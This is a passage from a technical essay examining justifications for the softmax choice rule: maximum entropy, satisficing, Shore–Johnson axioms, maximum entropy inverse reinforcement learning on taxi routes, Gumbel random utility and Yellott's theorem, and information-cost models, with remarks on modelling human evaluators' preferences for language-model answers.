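They differ, for example, when an observer starts out treating every possible set of probabilities for A, B and C as equally plausible and then learns that the average utility is exactly 1.575. All values of x between 0.575 and 0.7875 remain equally plausible, and averaging over them gives probabilities of 0.681, 0.213 and 0.106 instead of the softmax values. A defender of Jaynes could object to the starting assumption, but would then need a reason to prefer another one, and maximum entropy was supposed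 to make such reasons unnecessary.

### Coming within a margin of the best

Jeon and colleagues fix the average by assuming that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by a margin ε, and then maximize entropy. Their motivation is Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. On the running menu, a margin of 0.052 gives β = 3, a margin of 0.425 gives β = 1, and a margin of 1 gives β = 0. Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and the softmax rule are equivalent.

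I think this is where the argument claims too much.

Simon's satisficer applies a threshold to each choice, so someone who accepts only options worth at least 1 never picks C. The softmax rule requires only that average utility be high enough, and it gives C some probability at every finite β.

A fixed margin also gives a different β on each menu. With a margin of 0.425, β is 1 on the full menu, 0.65 when the person chooses between A and C, and 0.30 when the person chooses between A and B. Removing B lowers the odds of A over C from 7.4 to 3.7, so IIA fails even though choices on each menu follow a softmax. If two options differ by only 0.5, a coin flip falls short of the better one by 0.25 on average, so a shortfall of exactly 0.425 would require the person to pick the worse option 85% of the time. If the margin is instead an upper limit, maximum entropy predicts a coin flip in this case,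 but β still varies from menu to menu.

### What counts as an option

Entropy also depends on how the observer divides the possibilities, so Debreu's bus problem arises here too. If someone can walk around an obstacle by one path on the left or three on the right, all equally good, maximum entropy gives the left a probability of only one quarter.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction on 77 people recruited online. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw two additional paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand path. Given the first group's slight preference for the right, the softmax rule predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which reduces a path's weight when many others resemble it, predicted 47.5%. The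 data differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from theirs. The second group had only 37 people, so the true share could be well above or below 41%.

The observer can correct the prediction by minimizing KL divergence from a reference distribution q instead of maximizing entropy. The probability of choosing option a is then proportional to q(a)exp(βu(a)). If q gives the left path one half and each right-hand path one sixth, the prediction matches q when the paths are equally good. But to choose q, the observer has to know which paths people regard as alike, and maximum entropy doesn't provide that information.

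### Consistency and worst-case loss

Entropy is one of many measures of how spread out a distribution is. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued that consistency requires maximizing entropy in particular. Their axioms include the requirements that a method of inference give a single answer, that the answer not depend on the choice of coordinates, and that separate information about independent systems lead to the same answer whether we treat the systems one at a time or together. They concluded that only maximizing entropy, or minimizing KL divergence when there is a prior estimate, satisfies the axioms.

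Three years later, Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation..."*, reported an error that affects menus directly. When the possibilities are discrete, the result needs an axiom beyond the original ones, which states that information that already agrees with the prior estimate leaves it unchanged. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that one principle of common sense is enough to single out maximum entropy in a rather narrow setting.

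Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, rejects such uniqueness claims. Uffink argues that the proofs are flawed or assume too much, and that the reasonable part of the axioms also permits maximizing any of the Rényi entropies, a family that includes ordinary entropy. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, also find that the Shore–Johnson axioms allow a wider class of entropies.

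The alternatives give different choice rules. Maximizing the Rényi entropy of order 2, −log Σ p(a)², on the running menu with expected utility held at 1.575 gives probabilities of 0.621, 0.333 and 0.046. These probabilities fall linearly with utility instead of exponentially.

Ordinary and Rényi entropies treat independence differently. Suppose an observer knows that a student gets each of two test questions right two-thirds of the time, but not how the answers are related. Maximizing ordinary entropy gives a probability of 4/9 that both are right, as if the answers were independent. Maximizing the Rényi entropy of order 2 gives 5/12, which implies that a right answer to one question makes a right answer to the other less likely. That looks like a defect, since nothing the observer knows suggests such a link. But if the observer knows that the answers are independent, this is a further constraint,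 and both methods give 4/9. The objection to Rényi entropies therefore has force only if an observer who knows of no connection should assume that there is none.

Another defense treats prediction as a game, and Flemming Topsøe gave an early version of it in 1979. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the result: maximum entropy minimizes expected log loss when an adversary may choose the true distribution from those that fit the data. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a softmax forecast with β = 1, the expected loss on the running menu is

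log Σ exp(u(b)) − Σ p(a)u(a) = 2.408 − 1.575, or about 0.832,

whatever the true probabilities p are, provided that their average utility is 1.575. If a forecaster reports anything else, the adversary can choose the softmax distribution and make the loss higher than 0.832. The Bayesian forecast of 0.681, 0.213 and 0.106, for example, can lose as much as 0.879.

This argument is sound, but it depends on the penalty. If the penalty is squared error instead, the safest report is 0.621, 0.333 and 0.046, the same straight line as before. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid extended the game to other penalties, each with its own version of entropy. Log loss is a reasonable standard choice because it corresponds to the likelihood that statisticians usually maximize, but an observer's choice of penalty is little evidence of how people choose.

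### From a forecast to behavior

A softmax forecast can be the safest one and still describe a person's choices badly. For example, someone who picks A 57.5% of the time and B 42.5%, and never picks C, has an average utility of 1.575. The forecaster's guarantee holds for this person too, but no softmax rule with finite β describes their choices. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce doubted that maximum entropy applied to choice.

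One attempt to connect the forecast with behavior is to count sequences of choices. The overwhelming majority of 1,000-choice sequences with an average utility of about 1.575 contain A, B and C in nearly softmax proportions. The softmax proportions occur in tens of millions of times as many sequences as the proportions 70%, 17.5% and 12.5%. So if every sequence with that average were equally likely, we could confidently predict nearly softmax frequencies.

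The corresponding assumption about molecules has worked very well in physics. Applied to a person, it is a strong claim about behavior, because habits and aversions make some sequences of choices far more likely than others. Someone who dislikes C will avoid it in all 1,000 choices, however many sequences include it. An observer who has seen the frequencies has no reason to keep a forecast that disagrees with them.

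### Choosing among paths

Research on reward learning first used maximum entropy to model sequences of actions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to infer drivers' preferences from their routes, which is an example of inverse reinforcement learning. They described each path by features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and assumed that its reward was a weighted sum of these features.

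The problem was ambiguous in two ways. Many sets of weights make the same behavior optimal, including weights of zero, which make every path equally good. Many distributions over paths also have the same average features as the drivers' routes. Matching those averages is still worthwhile, because Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that if reward is a weighted sum of the features, an imitator who matches the averages earns the same average reward as the drivers, whatever the weights are.

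Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over paths that matches the average features and has the highest entropy. The Lagrange argument now has one multiplier per feature, and gives

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path)),

where f(path) lists the path's features and θ lists the multipliers. The multipliers play the role of reward weights. To find them, the method raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the drivers' routes than in the model's, and lowers it in the opposite case, until the averages agree.

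The derivation doesn't assume that drivers care about the route features that carry weight in the model. In the taxi study below, the fitted model added a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counted against routes made up of many short roads. Drivers need not care how a map divides roads into segments. The penalty may stand in for something else about such routes, and the multiplier would be the same either way.

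The path model mainly changes the unit of choice from a single action to a whole path. Suppose three equally good paths connect two places. At the first fork, one branch leads to path 3, and the other leads to a second fork between paths 1 and 2. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. An action-based model, which earlier methods used, applies softmax separately at every fork, using the reward of the best route available after each turn, so it gives path 3 a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each.

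Ziebart and colleagues regard the second result as a defect, because the probabilities depend on where the road forks and change on the return trip. The action-based model can even favor an inferior path. If path 3 is worth 0.5 less than each of the others, it gets 38% and they get 31% each. But equal probabilities may not be right either. If paths 1 and 2 share most of their length, a driver might well think of them as one route, and then 50% for path 3 and 25% for each of the others would be a better prediction. The walkers' choices in Bobu and colleagues' experiment were closer to this prediction than to equal probabilities.

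Ziebart and colleagues compared the models using GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, cyclic or noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each path. They fitted the path model over a limited class of reasonably good paths to save computation.

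| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest expected route | 72.38% | 43.12% | not available |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | not available |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | not available |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum margin method seeks weights that make the observed route clearly better than any alternative. Maximum entropy performed better than this and the other methods on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It matched only 1.5 percentage points more of the route distance than the action-based model did, but it assigned almost three times as much probability to the actual route on a typical trip.

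These results are only weak evidence for the exponential form. The route-matching scores depend only on the path model's most likely path, which would be the path with the highest reward under any rule that gives better paths higher probabilities. The log probabilities test the whole distribution, but they were reported only for two models, both exponential. The comparison therefore supports applying softmax to whole paths instead of single turns, but it does not show whether another function of path reward would have done better.

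### Random outcomes and causal entropy

A taxi driver's turn usually has a predictable result, but when actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's exponential weight by the probability of its random events. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) describes the original argument for this formula as heuristic and gives a rigorous one, showing that the formula minimizes KL divergence from the environment's dynamics while matching the features. It also shows that the published algorithms only approximate the quantities needed for learning, and that an exact algorithm recovers rewards better.

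The formula can be a poor model of choice even though its derivation is rigorous. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the formula gives two-thirds of the probability to the safe route, one-third to a successful shortcut and practically none to a failed one. No agent can produce that distribution, because half of all attempts at the shortcut fail. The formula treats a successful shortcut as something the agent can choose, with log 2, or 0.693, subtracted from its reward.

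Causal entropy, which Ziebart introduced in later work, removes this error by counting only the randomness in the agent's actions. At each step it measures the entropy of the next action given what the agent knows at that point, and then adds up the steps. Maximizing it while matching the features gives a softmax at every step:

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where s is the current state. Without discounting, and with β absorbed into the scale of reward, the two values satisfy

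Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(next state)] and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b)).

Here r is the immediate reward and E is the average over random outcomes. This is the soft Bellman equation, which Pitis derives from axioms about the value of menus. The ordinary Bellman equation has the maximum of Q in place of the logarithm. In the example, the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so the agent almost never takes it.

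When outcomes are certain, the equation reduces to the 2008 path model. At the first fork in the three-path example, the branch with two equally good paths is worth log 2 more than the other, so the driver takes it with probability two thirds, and each path again has probability one third. By this standard, the action-based model was wrong because it valued each branch only by its best path.

Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching justification requires reward to be a weighted sum of fixed features. Developers often represent rewards with neural networks instead. They can still fit the same softmax model by maximum likelihood, and this appears to work well in practice, but the original maximum entropy argument no longer justifies the model.

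## Random utility with Gumbel noise

A maximum entropy forecast doesn't explain why a person chooses inconsistently. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed an explanation. When someone compares two specimens of handwriting, their impression of each one's quality fluctuates from one look to the next, and they prefer whichever makes the better impression at that moment. They therefore sometimes prefer the worse specimen, and do so more often when the two are close in quality.

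In what economists call a random utility model, a person's reading of each option is its utility plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the highest reading. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution. In Case V, the simplest version of his model, they all have the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 1 and two options differ in utility by 1, the person picks the better one 76% of the time.

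Nobody can observe the scale of excellence directly, so Thurstone defined it as the spacing on which impressions of a specimen are normally distributed, and therefore denied that normality was an assumption. The testable claim is that the same spacing also makes impressions of the other specimens normal. Thurstone thought that only one shape of distribution could pass this test, and suggested trying others, such as the triangular. But if something else, such as money payoffs, fixes the utility scale, the shape of the noise becomes an assumption that could be false.

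### From Gumbel noise to the softmax rule

The softmax rule follows if the errors come from a Gumbel distribution instead. A standard Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The distribution has a long right tail, a mean of 0.577 and a standard deviation of 1.283.

Suppose every option gets its own independent standard Gumbel error. Write w(a) for exp(u(a)) and W for the sum of these weights over the menu. The reading of option a falls below t if its error falls below t − u(a), which has probability

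exp(−w(a)e^(−t)).

Because the errors are independent, we can multiply these probabilities to find the chance that every reading falls below t:

exp(−We^(−t)).

This is the distribution of the highest reading. Its density at t is We^(−t) exp(−We^(−t)).

Now suppose that a has the highest reading, and that this reading is t. The density for this is the density of a's own reading at t, times the probability that all the other readings are lower:

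w(a)e^(−t) exp(−w(a)e^(−t)) × exp(−(W − w(a))e^(−t)) = w(a)e^(−t) exp(−We^(−t)).

This is w(a)/W times the density of the highest reading for every t. Option a therefore has the highest reading with probability w(a)/W, which is the softmax rule with β = 1.

If two options' utilities differ by d, the better one is chosen with probability e^d/(e^d + 1), or 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This happens whenever the other option's error exceeds its own by less than d, so the difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution.

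The size of the noise determines β. If we divide every error by β, the person compares u(a) + G(a)/β across options, where G(a) is a standard Gumbel draw. Multiplying all the readings by β doesn't change which is highest, so this is the same as comparing βu(a) + G(a), and the softmax rule follows with inverse temperature β. The standard deviation of the noise is 1.283/β, or 0.43 when β = 3. The mean of the noise makes no difference because it shifts every reading equally.

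The psychologists Holman and Marley found this result but didn't publish it, and Luce and Patrick Suppes credited them with it in 1965. Holman and Marley's proof amounts to a race between alarm clocks, one for each option, where the clock for option a rings at an average rate of exp(u(a)). A Gumbel draw is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, so the option with the highest reading is the one whose clock rings first. In the running example, the clocks for A, B and C ring at rates of 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. A's clock therefore rings first with probability 7.389/11.107, or 0.665.

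McFadden brought the model into economics in 1974. Some economists call the noise "Weibull", as *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) does, but statisticians usually use that name for a different distribution.

### Yellott's theorem

Other kinds of noise also produce probabilistic choice, but Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that only Gumbel noise leads to the softmax rule when there are three or more options. The theorem assumes that the errors are independent, identically distributed and added to the utilities. It also assumes that the difference between two errors has a continuous distribution function that is strictly increasing everywhere, which rules out probabilities of 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, choices from a menu of three or more options and from all its smaller menus satisfy IIA for all utilities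 if and only if the noise is Gumbel, with any location and scale.

IIA must hold whatever the utilities are for it to imply Gumbel noise. If three options are equally good, any independent and identically distributed noise gives each a choice probability of one third, and one half in every pair, so IIA holds by symmetry. Earlier proofs by McFadden and by Yellott needed extra conditions on the noise, which the 1977 theorem removed.

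Choices between pairs alone don't require Gumbel noise. Adams and Messick had shown in 1957 that odds multiply along a chain only if the difference between two errors is logistic, but errors that aren't Gumbel can also have logistic differences. The simplest example is a Gumbel distribution reversed so that its long tail is on the left. Reversing both errors changes only the sign of their difference, and the logistic distribution is symmetric, so the pairwise probabilities stay the same. But when all three options are available, the probabilities of choosing A, B and C change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.702, 0.245 and 0.053. With the reversed noise, the odds of A over C are 7.4 when they are the only options and 13.1 when B is also available.

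In 1964, R. G. Laha constructed a non-Gumbel error distribution that also produces the logistic curve. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that the difference between two independent errors is normal only if both errors are normal. If we assume that the errors are independent and identically distributed, we could therefore infer normal noise from perfect pairwise data that followed the normal curve, but we couldn't infer Gumbel noise from perfect pairwise data that followed the logistic curve.

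The reversed Gumbel distribution also matters when people pick the worst option. Suppose an evaluator's readings of A, B and C have standard Gumbel errors, and the evaluator rejects the answer with the lowest reading. This is the same as reversing the signs of all the readings and picking the highest, which also reverses the noise. The evaluator rejects C with probability 0.702, while a softmax rule applied to the reversed utilities predicts 0.665. Luce proved in 1959 that no model of this kind satisfies the choice axiom for both best and worst choices, unless all the options are equally likely. Yellott points out that both could satisfy it if the person reversed the utilities but not the errors, though it is hard to see why someone looking at the same answers would do that.

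### Copies of every option

Yellott also looked for a condition on choice that is weaker than Luce's axiom but still leads to Gumbel noise. Suppose someone picks one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and is then offered ten identical servings of each instead. If they still take only one drink, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott calls this invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set. Luce's axiom implies it, but the reverse is false without further assumptions.

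In a random utility model with a separate error for each cup, the person effectively compares the best reading among the coffees with the best among the teas and milks. If a single error falls below x with probability F(x), the highest of k errors does so with probability F(x) to the power k. For a Gumbel distribution this is

exp(−ke^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − log k))),

which is the same distribution moved to the right by log k. Each kind of drink gets the same bonus, so the probabilities don't change. Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise has this property for every k. If a person's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and coffee is better than tea by 1, the person picks coffee 76% of the time from one cup of each, but about 89% of the time from ten cups of each. The best of ten normal errors varies less than a single error does, which helps the better drink. If the errors can't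 exceed some limit, the person ends up almost certain to pick the best drink as the number of copies grows.

The problem with this argument is its assumption that each cup gets an independent error. Someone who knows that the ten cups of coffee are identical has no reason to evaluate them separately. If all ten share one error, the expansion leaves the choice probabilities unchanged under any noise distribution, so the condition no longer favors Gumbel. Debreu's objection to IIA concerns the same assumption. In Yellott's model, offering ten cups of coffee and one cup of tea would give coffee an unfair advantage. Copying every drink equally often hides this because all the drinks get the same advantage.

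### Where Gumbel noise could come from

Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that there is no clear economic or psychological reason for the noise to have a Gumbel distribution. The best candidate is an argument Thompson and Singh published in 1967. They treated a sensation as the result of many independent stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the maximum, extreme value theory gives one of three limiting distributions. Hamilton and colleagues note that the limit is Gumbel when the stimuli are normal, lognormal, logistic or exponential.

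A second limit, the Fréchet distribution, arises when very large stimuli are common. It also leads to the Bradley–Terry model, but an option's strength is then a power of the scale of its sensation. If that power is 1, an option whose sensations are twice as large as another's is chosen over it two-thirds of the time. Taking the maximum therefore makes choice probabilities exponential in utility only with a further assumption about the stimuli.

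People may not judge by the maximum. An evaluator who weighs an answer's accuracy, clarity and tone is adding up impressions, which favors normal noise. One who judges by the most striking good point is taking a maximum. An evaluator could equally judge an answer by its worst mistake, which is a minimum. The limiting distribution is then typically a reflected Gumbel, which gives the same choice probabilities as softmax for pairs but different ones for larger menus.

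A version of the argument works with any continuous distribution of stimuli. Hamilton and colleagues trace the underlying family of distributions to Lehmann in 1953, and its use for comparisons to Bradley in 1965. Suppose an evaluator gets three independent impressions from answer A and one from answer B, all from the same distribution, and prefers the answer that produced the best impression. Each of the four impressions is equally likely to be the best, so the evaluator prefers A three times out of four. In general, each answer's weight in Luce's formula is the number of impressions it produces. This gives a softmax rule only if we assume that the number of impressions grows exponentially with utility. But a long answer might produce more impressions than a short one without being any better.

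Gumbel noise probably became popular more for convenience than for psychological reasons. In the 1976 survey, McFadden reported that computing the choice probabilities for correlated normal noise was easy with three options, demanding with four or five and impractical with more. The softmax formula needs no such computation, and its log likelihood has no misleading local peaks when utility is a weighted sum of features. These were good reasons to use the model in 1976, but they aren't evidence that people's errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

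### Errors and hidden tastes

So far the noise has been in the chooser's mind. Economists often use it instead to represent fixed differences in taste between people, as McFadden does in Access Magazine. The noise then consists of everything that affects a person's utility but is hidden from the observer, and it does not include mistakes by the chooser.

Giving people the same comparison twice can distinguish random errors from fixed differences in taste. Suppose a group picks A over B 73.1% of the time. If each person makes fresh errors at each comparison, they will make the same choice both times 61% of the time. If the noise comes entirely from fixed differences in taste, everyone will repeat their first choice.

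The two accounts also imply different average utilities. If the noise is error in a person's judgment, someone who chooses from the running menu with β = 1 gets an average utility of 1.575. If the noise is instead a real but hidden part of utility, averaging zero for each option, the person always gets the best option, and its average value is 2.408. This is the value that Pitis's axioms give the menu, and the extra 0.832 is again the entropy of the choice. An economist who uses the second figure to measure the benefit of a new option assumes that people who choose C really are better off with it.

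Thurstone's basic model describes one observer who compares each pair many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each person judges a pair only once, but thought this less certain for handwriting and English composition than for lifted weights. Thurstone wrote that the extension is safe if prejudices for or against particular elements don't split the group. *Three Psychophysical Laws* stresses that the choice frequencies are proportions of similar judgments, not correct ones. If 73% of evaluators prefer A, we can't conclude from the model alone that the other 27% are mistaken.

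Neither reason for Gumbel noise carries over well to hidden tastes. Thompson and Singh's argument is about how a sensation forms, whereas hidden tastes are more likely to be the sum of many things the observer left out. A sum of many small, independent influences is approximately normal.

### Large utility gaps

Luce published a table in 1959 showing that his axiom and Thurstone's Case V make nearly the same predictions for pairs when differences are moderate. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a third model in 1969, in which an option becomes eligible to be chosen when a fluctuating level of excitation passes its threshold. For pairs, this model is equivalent to random utility with exponential noise. According to Yellott, all three models fitted Dawkins's large collection of pairwise data very well.

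The curves separate when one option is much better than the other. To compare them fairly, we can give the difference between the two errors the same standard deviation under both models and use that standard deviation as the unit for the utility gap. Under the softmax rule, one unit is a utility difference of 1.814/β.

| Utility gap, in standard deviations | Chance of picking the worse option, logistic | Chance of picking the worse option, normal |
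|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.43% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.071% | 0.0032% |

At a gap of 1, the logistic chooser makes slightly fewer errors than the normal chooser. Their error rates are equal at a gap of about 1.75, and beyond that the normal chooser's error rate falls much faster. At a gap of 4, the logistic chooser errs about 22 times as often as the normal chooser.

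The logistic and normal curves also imply different utility gaps from the same choices, especially when evaluators almost always prefer one answer. If they prefer it 75% of the time, the logistic curve implies a gap of 0.61 and the normal curve a gap of 0.67. At 99.9%, the gaps are 3.8 and 3.1, and at 99.99% they are 5.1 and 3.7.

More data could in principle distinguish the logistic curve from the normal, but a developer would need a lot of it. In 10,000 comparisons of two answers 4 standard deviations apart, we would expect seven errors under the logistic curve and probably none under the normal. An evaluator who accidentally selects the wrong answer once in 500 comparisons would make about 20 errors, more than either curve predicts.

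Developers usually infer large gaps from chains of smaller ones. Suppose there are five answers in order of quality, and each beats the next about 84% of the time. The normal and logistic curves can both fit these neighboring pairs perfectly, but they give different predictions for the best and worst answers. The worst would beat the best about once in 32,000 comparisons under the normal curve, and about once in 790 under the logistic curve.

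The choice of curve matters less if the developer only wants to rank the answers. In this example, both curves put the five answers in the same order. The choice matters more when a system maximizes average reward, because the average depends on how much worse the worst answers are. A system that usually gives excellent answers and occasionally a terrible one may have a higher or lower average than a consistently decent one, depending on the curve.

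In 1975, Charles Manski proposed a way to avoid choosing a curve. As McFadden describes it, the method assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features and finds the weights that correctly predict the most choices. Under suitable conditions and with enough data, these are the right weights up to a common multiple, whatever the noise distribution. But the method uses the data less efficiently than one that assumes the right curve, and the weights alone don't give the probability of an error.

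### Unequal noise

Yellott's theorem and the Gumbel derivation both assume that every option has equally noisy readings. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) explained why choice frequencies can mislead when some specimens are harder to judge than others. Suppose the impressions of specimens A, B and C have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. If B is better than A by 1, and C is better than B by 1.5, then B beats A and C beats B equally often, 71% of the time. Someone who inferred utility gaps from these frequencies alone would think the two gaps were equal.

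In a second example, B and C are both better than A by 2, but C is much more ambiguous. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for A and B, and 3 for C. With normal noise, B beats A 92% of the time, C beats A only 74% of the time, and B and C each win half of their comparisons with each other.

No model that gives each option a single score and uses one strictly increasing link function can fit these results. The even split between B and C requires equal scores, and equal scores would make them beat A equally often. A developer could look for this failure in pairwise data, without menus of three. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons scores B at 1.73 above A and C at only 1.44 above A. C scores lower than B because it is more ambiguous, not because it is worse. Ambiguity would instead raise the score of an answer worse than its competitors, because noise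 brings the choice probabilities closer to one half.

Thurstone thought it was probably safe to assume equal noise for lifted weights, since the cylinders all look alike and careful experimenters even keep them at the same temperature. He thought the assumption was unlikely to hold for English compositions. Answers from a language model are much more like compositions, because a short factual answer is easy to judge, while a long argument about an unfamiliar subject may impress an evaluator one day and not the next.

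### Correlated noise

Thurstone also described two ways the errors in a comparison can be correlated. A reader in a generous mood may think better of both specimens, which makes the errors positively correlated. Contrast makes them negatively correlated, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one next to it look worse.

Yellott's theorem requires the errors to be independent. If we add the same random amount to every option's independent Gumbel error, the option with the highest utility stays the same, so choices still follow the softmax rule, even though the errors are now correlated and generally no longer Gumbel. Yellott concludes that we can't identify the noise distribution from choices once the errors may be correlated.

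Softmax becomes inaccurate when some options share more of their noise than others. Suppose three answers are equally good and have equally large normal errors, but two are similar, so an evaluator who overrates one tends to overrate the other. Any two of the answers compared alone still split the wins evenly, whatever the correlation between their errors. With all three available, each wins a third of the time if the errors are independent. If the errors of the similar pair have a correlation of 0.5, the third answer wins 38% of the time. This rises to 45% at a correlation of 0.9 and to half at 1, as with the car in the example of the two buses.

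A model that allows for correlations is hard to estimate. Thurstone noticed that if every pair of specimens has its own correlation, each new comparison adds an unknown as well as an equation, so there are always more unknowns than equations. Thurstone therefore assumed one correlation for the whole set. With five specimens this leaves nine unknowns and ten equations, and with fewer than five the problem has no unique solution. However, a single correlation can't represent two specimens that resemble each other more than they resemble a third.

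## Noisy choice as the best response to a cost of precision

In a random utility model, the chooser can't change the noise, but another group of models lets the chooser reduce it through effort. In these models, the chooser knows the utility of every option and has default probabilities, the chances of picking each option before utility has any influence. Departing from these defaults takes effort, so the chooser departs only as far as the effort is worthwhile.

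Write q(a) for the default probability of option a. The standard version measures the departure by KL divergence and charges 1/β per nat. The chooser selects probabilities p to maximize

Σ p(a)u(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

The best probabilities are

p\*(a) = q(a) exp(βu(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(b) exp(βu(b)).

To check this, rearrange the formula for p\* to get u(a) = (1/β)(log p\*(a) − log q(a) + log Z), and put that into the objective. The default terms cancel, leaving

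(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p, p\*).

Nothing the chooser does affects log Z, and the KL divergence is positive unless p equals p\*. So p\* is the only optimum.

Suppose a form has the worse of two options already ticked, and a person who gave the form no thought would leave that option ticked 90% of the time. The better option is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and β = 2. The weights are 0.1 × e², or 0.739, for the better option and 0.9 for the worse one, so the person chooses the better option 45% of the time. The plain softmax rule gives 88%. Moving from 10% to 45% raises expected utility by 0.351 and costs 0.204. Reaching 88% would cost 0.838, and certainty would cost 1.151, which is more than the better option is worth.

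The log odds of a over b are now β(u(a) − u(b)) + log(q(a)/q(b)), which is 2 − 2.197 in the example. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give the worse option the higher score. A researcher can detect this mistake by raising the stakes, which widens the utility gap but leaves the default term unchanged. If the gap doubles to 2, the person picks the better option 86% of the time. Ticking one of the options at random on each form doesn't restore the plain softmax rule. With the original gap of 1, the person would pick the better option 45% of the time when the worse one is ticked and 99% of the time when the better one is, for an average of 72%.

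If the default q is uniform, it cancels from the formula, leaving the plain softmax rule. The argument therefore supports that rule only for someone who would choose uniformly at random if they made no effort.

Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs*, note that the version with a default can avoid independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In Debreu's bus example, a default of one half for the car and one quarter for each bus gives the expected answer. But this works only because the default odds of the car over the red bus rose from 1 to 2 when the blue bus was added. Pitis points out that if the default odds between any two options are the same on every menu, Luce's axiom holds with weights q(a)exp(βu(a)).

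Developers use the same formula when they tune a language model with a KL penalty, taking the model before tuning as the default. Pitis notes that adjusting both β and the scale of the learned reward is redundant, because only their product matters.

### From a constraint to a price

With a uniform default, this is the maximum entropy problem with its constraint replaced by a penalty in the objective. In the running example, where A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities for β = 1 have the highest entropy of any with an expected utility of 1.575. They also have the highest expected utility of any with an entropy of at least 0.832 nats, which is how Evans and Prokopenko set up the chooser's problem. And they maximize the sum of expected utility and entropy when one nat counts as much as one unit of utility.

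The meaning of β changes, though. Jaynes's observer calculates β from a known average, so it reflects the observer's information. Here 1/β is the utility the chooser gives up per unit of precision, so β describes the chooser and should carry over to new menus as long as that amount stays the same. Ortega and Braun (2012) draw this distinction in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, where they explain that the same formula can serve as a principle for estimation or for acting with limited capacity.

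A constant cost per nat is also different from a fixed capacity. Suppose a person can use up to 0.266 nats on each decision, the amount that the chooser with β = 1 uses on the running menu. Starting from a uniform default, that limit allows an 85% chance of picking the better option in any pair, whether the utilities differ by 2 or by 0.01. Fitting a softmax rule to these choices would give β = 0.86 for the first pair and about 171 for the second. For β to stay constant, the person must be able to use as much precision as they like at a constant cost per nat.

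### Why charge for KL divergence?

One source of the cost is the difficulty of carrying out a decision. A typist knows which key to press, but must type more slowly to hit it more reliably. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, study a decision maker who must exert effort to implement any desired outcome. They use axioms to characterize a particular disutility of effort, with the softmax rule as a special case. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, assume a cost for reducing entropy and prove that their model is equivalent to a neural model in which utility is random and depends on context.

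Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from what it costs to narrow down a set of possibilities. They assume that the cost depends only on the share of probability that survives, that smaller shares cost more, and that narrowing in two steps costs the sum of the steps. If f(p) is the cost of narrowing to a share p, then

f(pr) = f(p) + f(r),

and the solution is f(p) = −(1/β) log p. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one therefore costs three times as much as narrowing two to one. Their physical model is a single gas molecule in a box. At constant temperature, squeezing it into a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to −log p. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions follows the same formula with a different conversion factor, which is the role of 1/β.

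For a choice that ends in option a, the corresponding cost is (1/β) log(p(a)/q(a)). Averaging this over the final probabilities p gives the KL cost. In the form example, the cost is 0.753 for the better option and −0.247 for the worse one. If the cost represents mental effort, it is hard to say what a negative value would mean.

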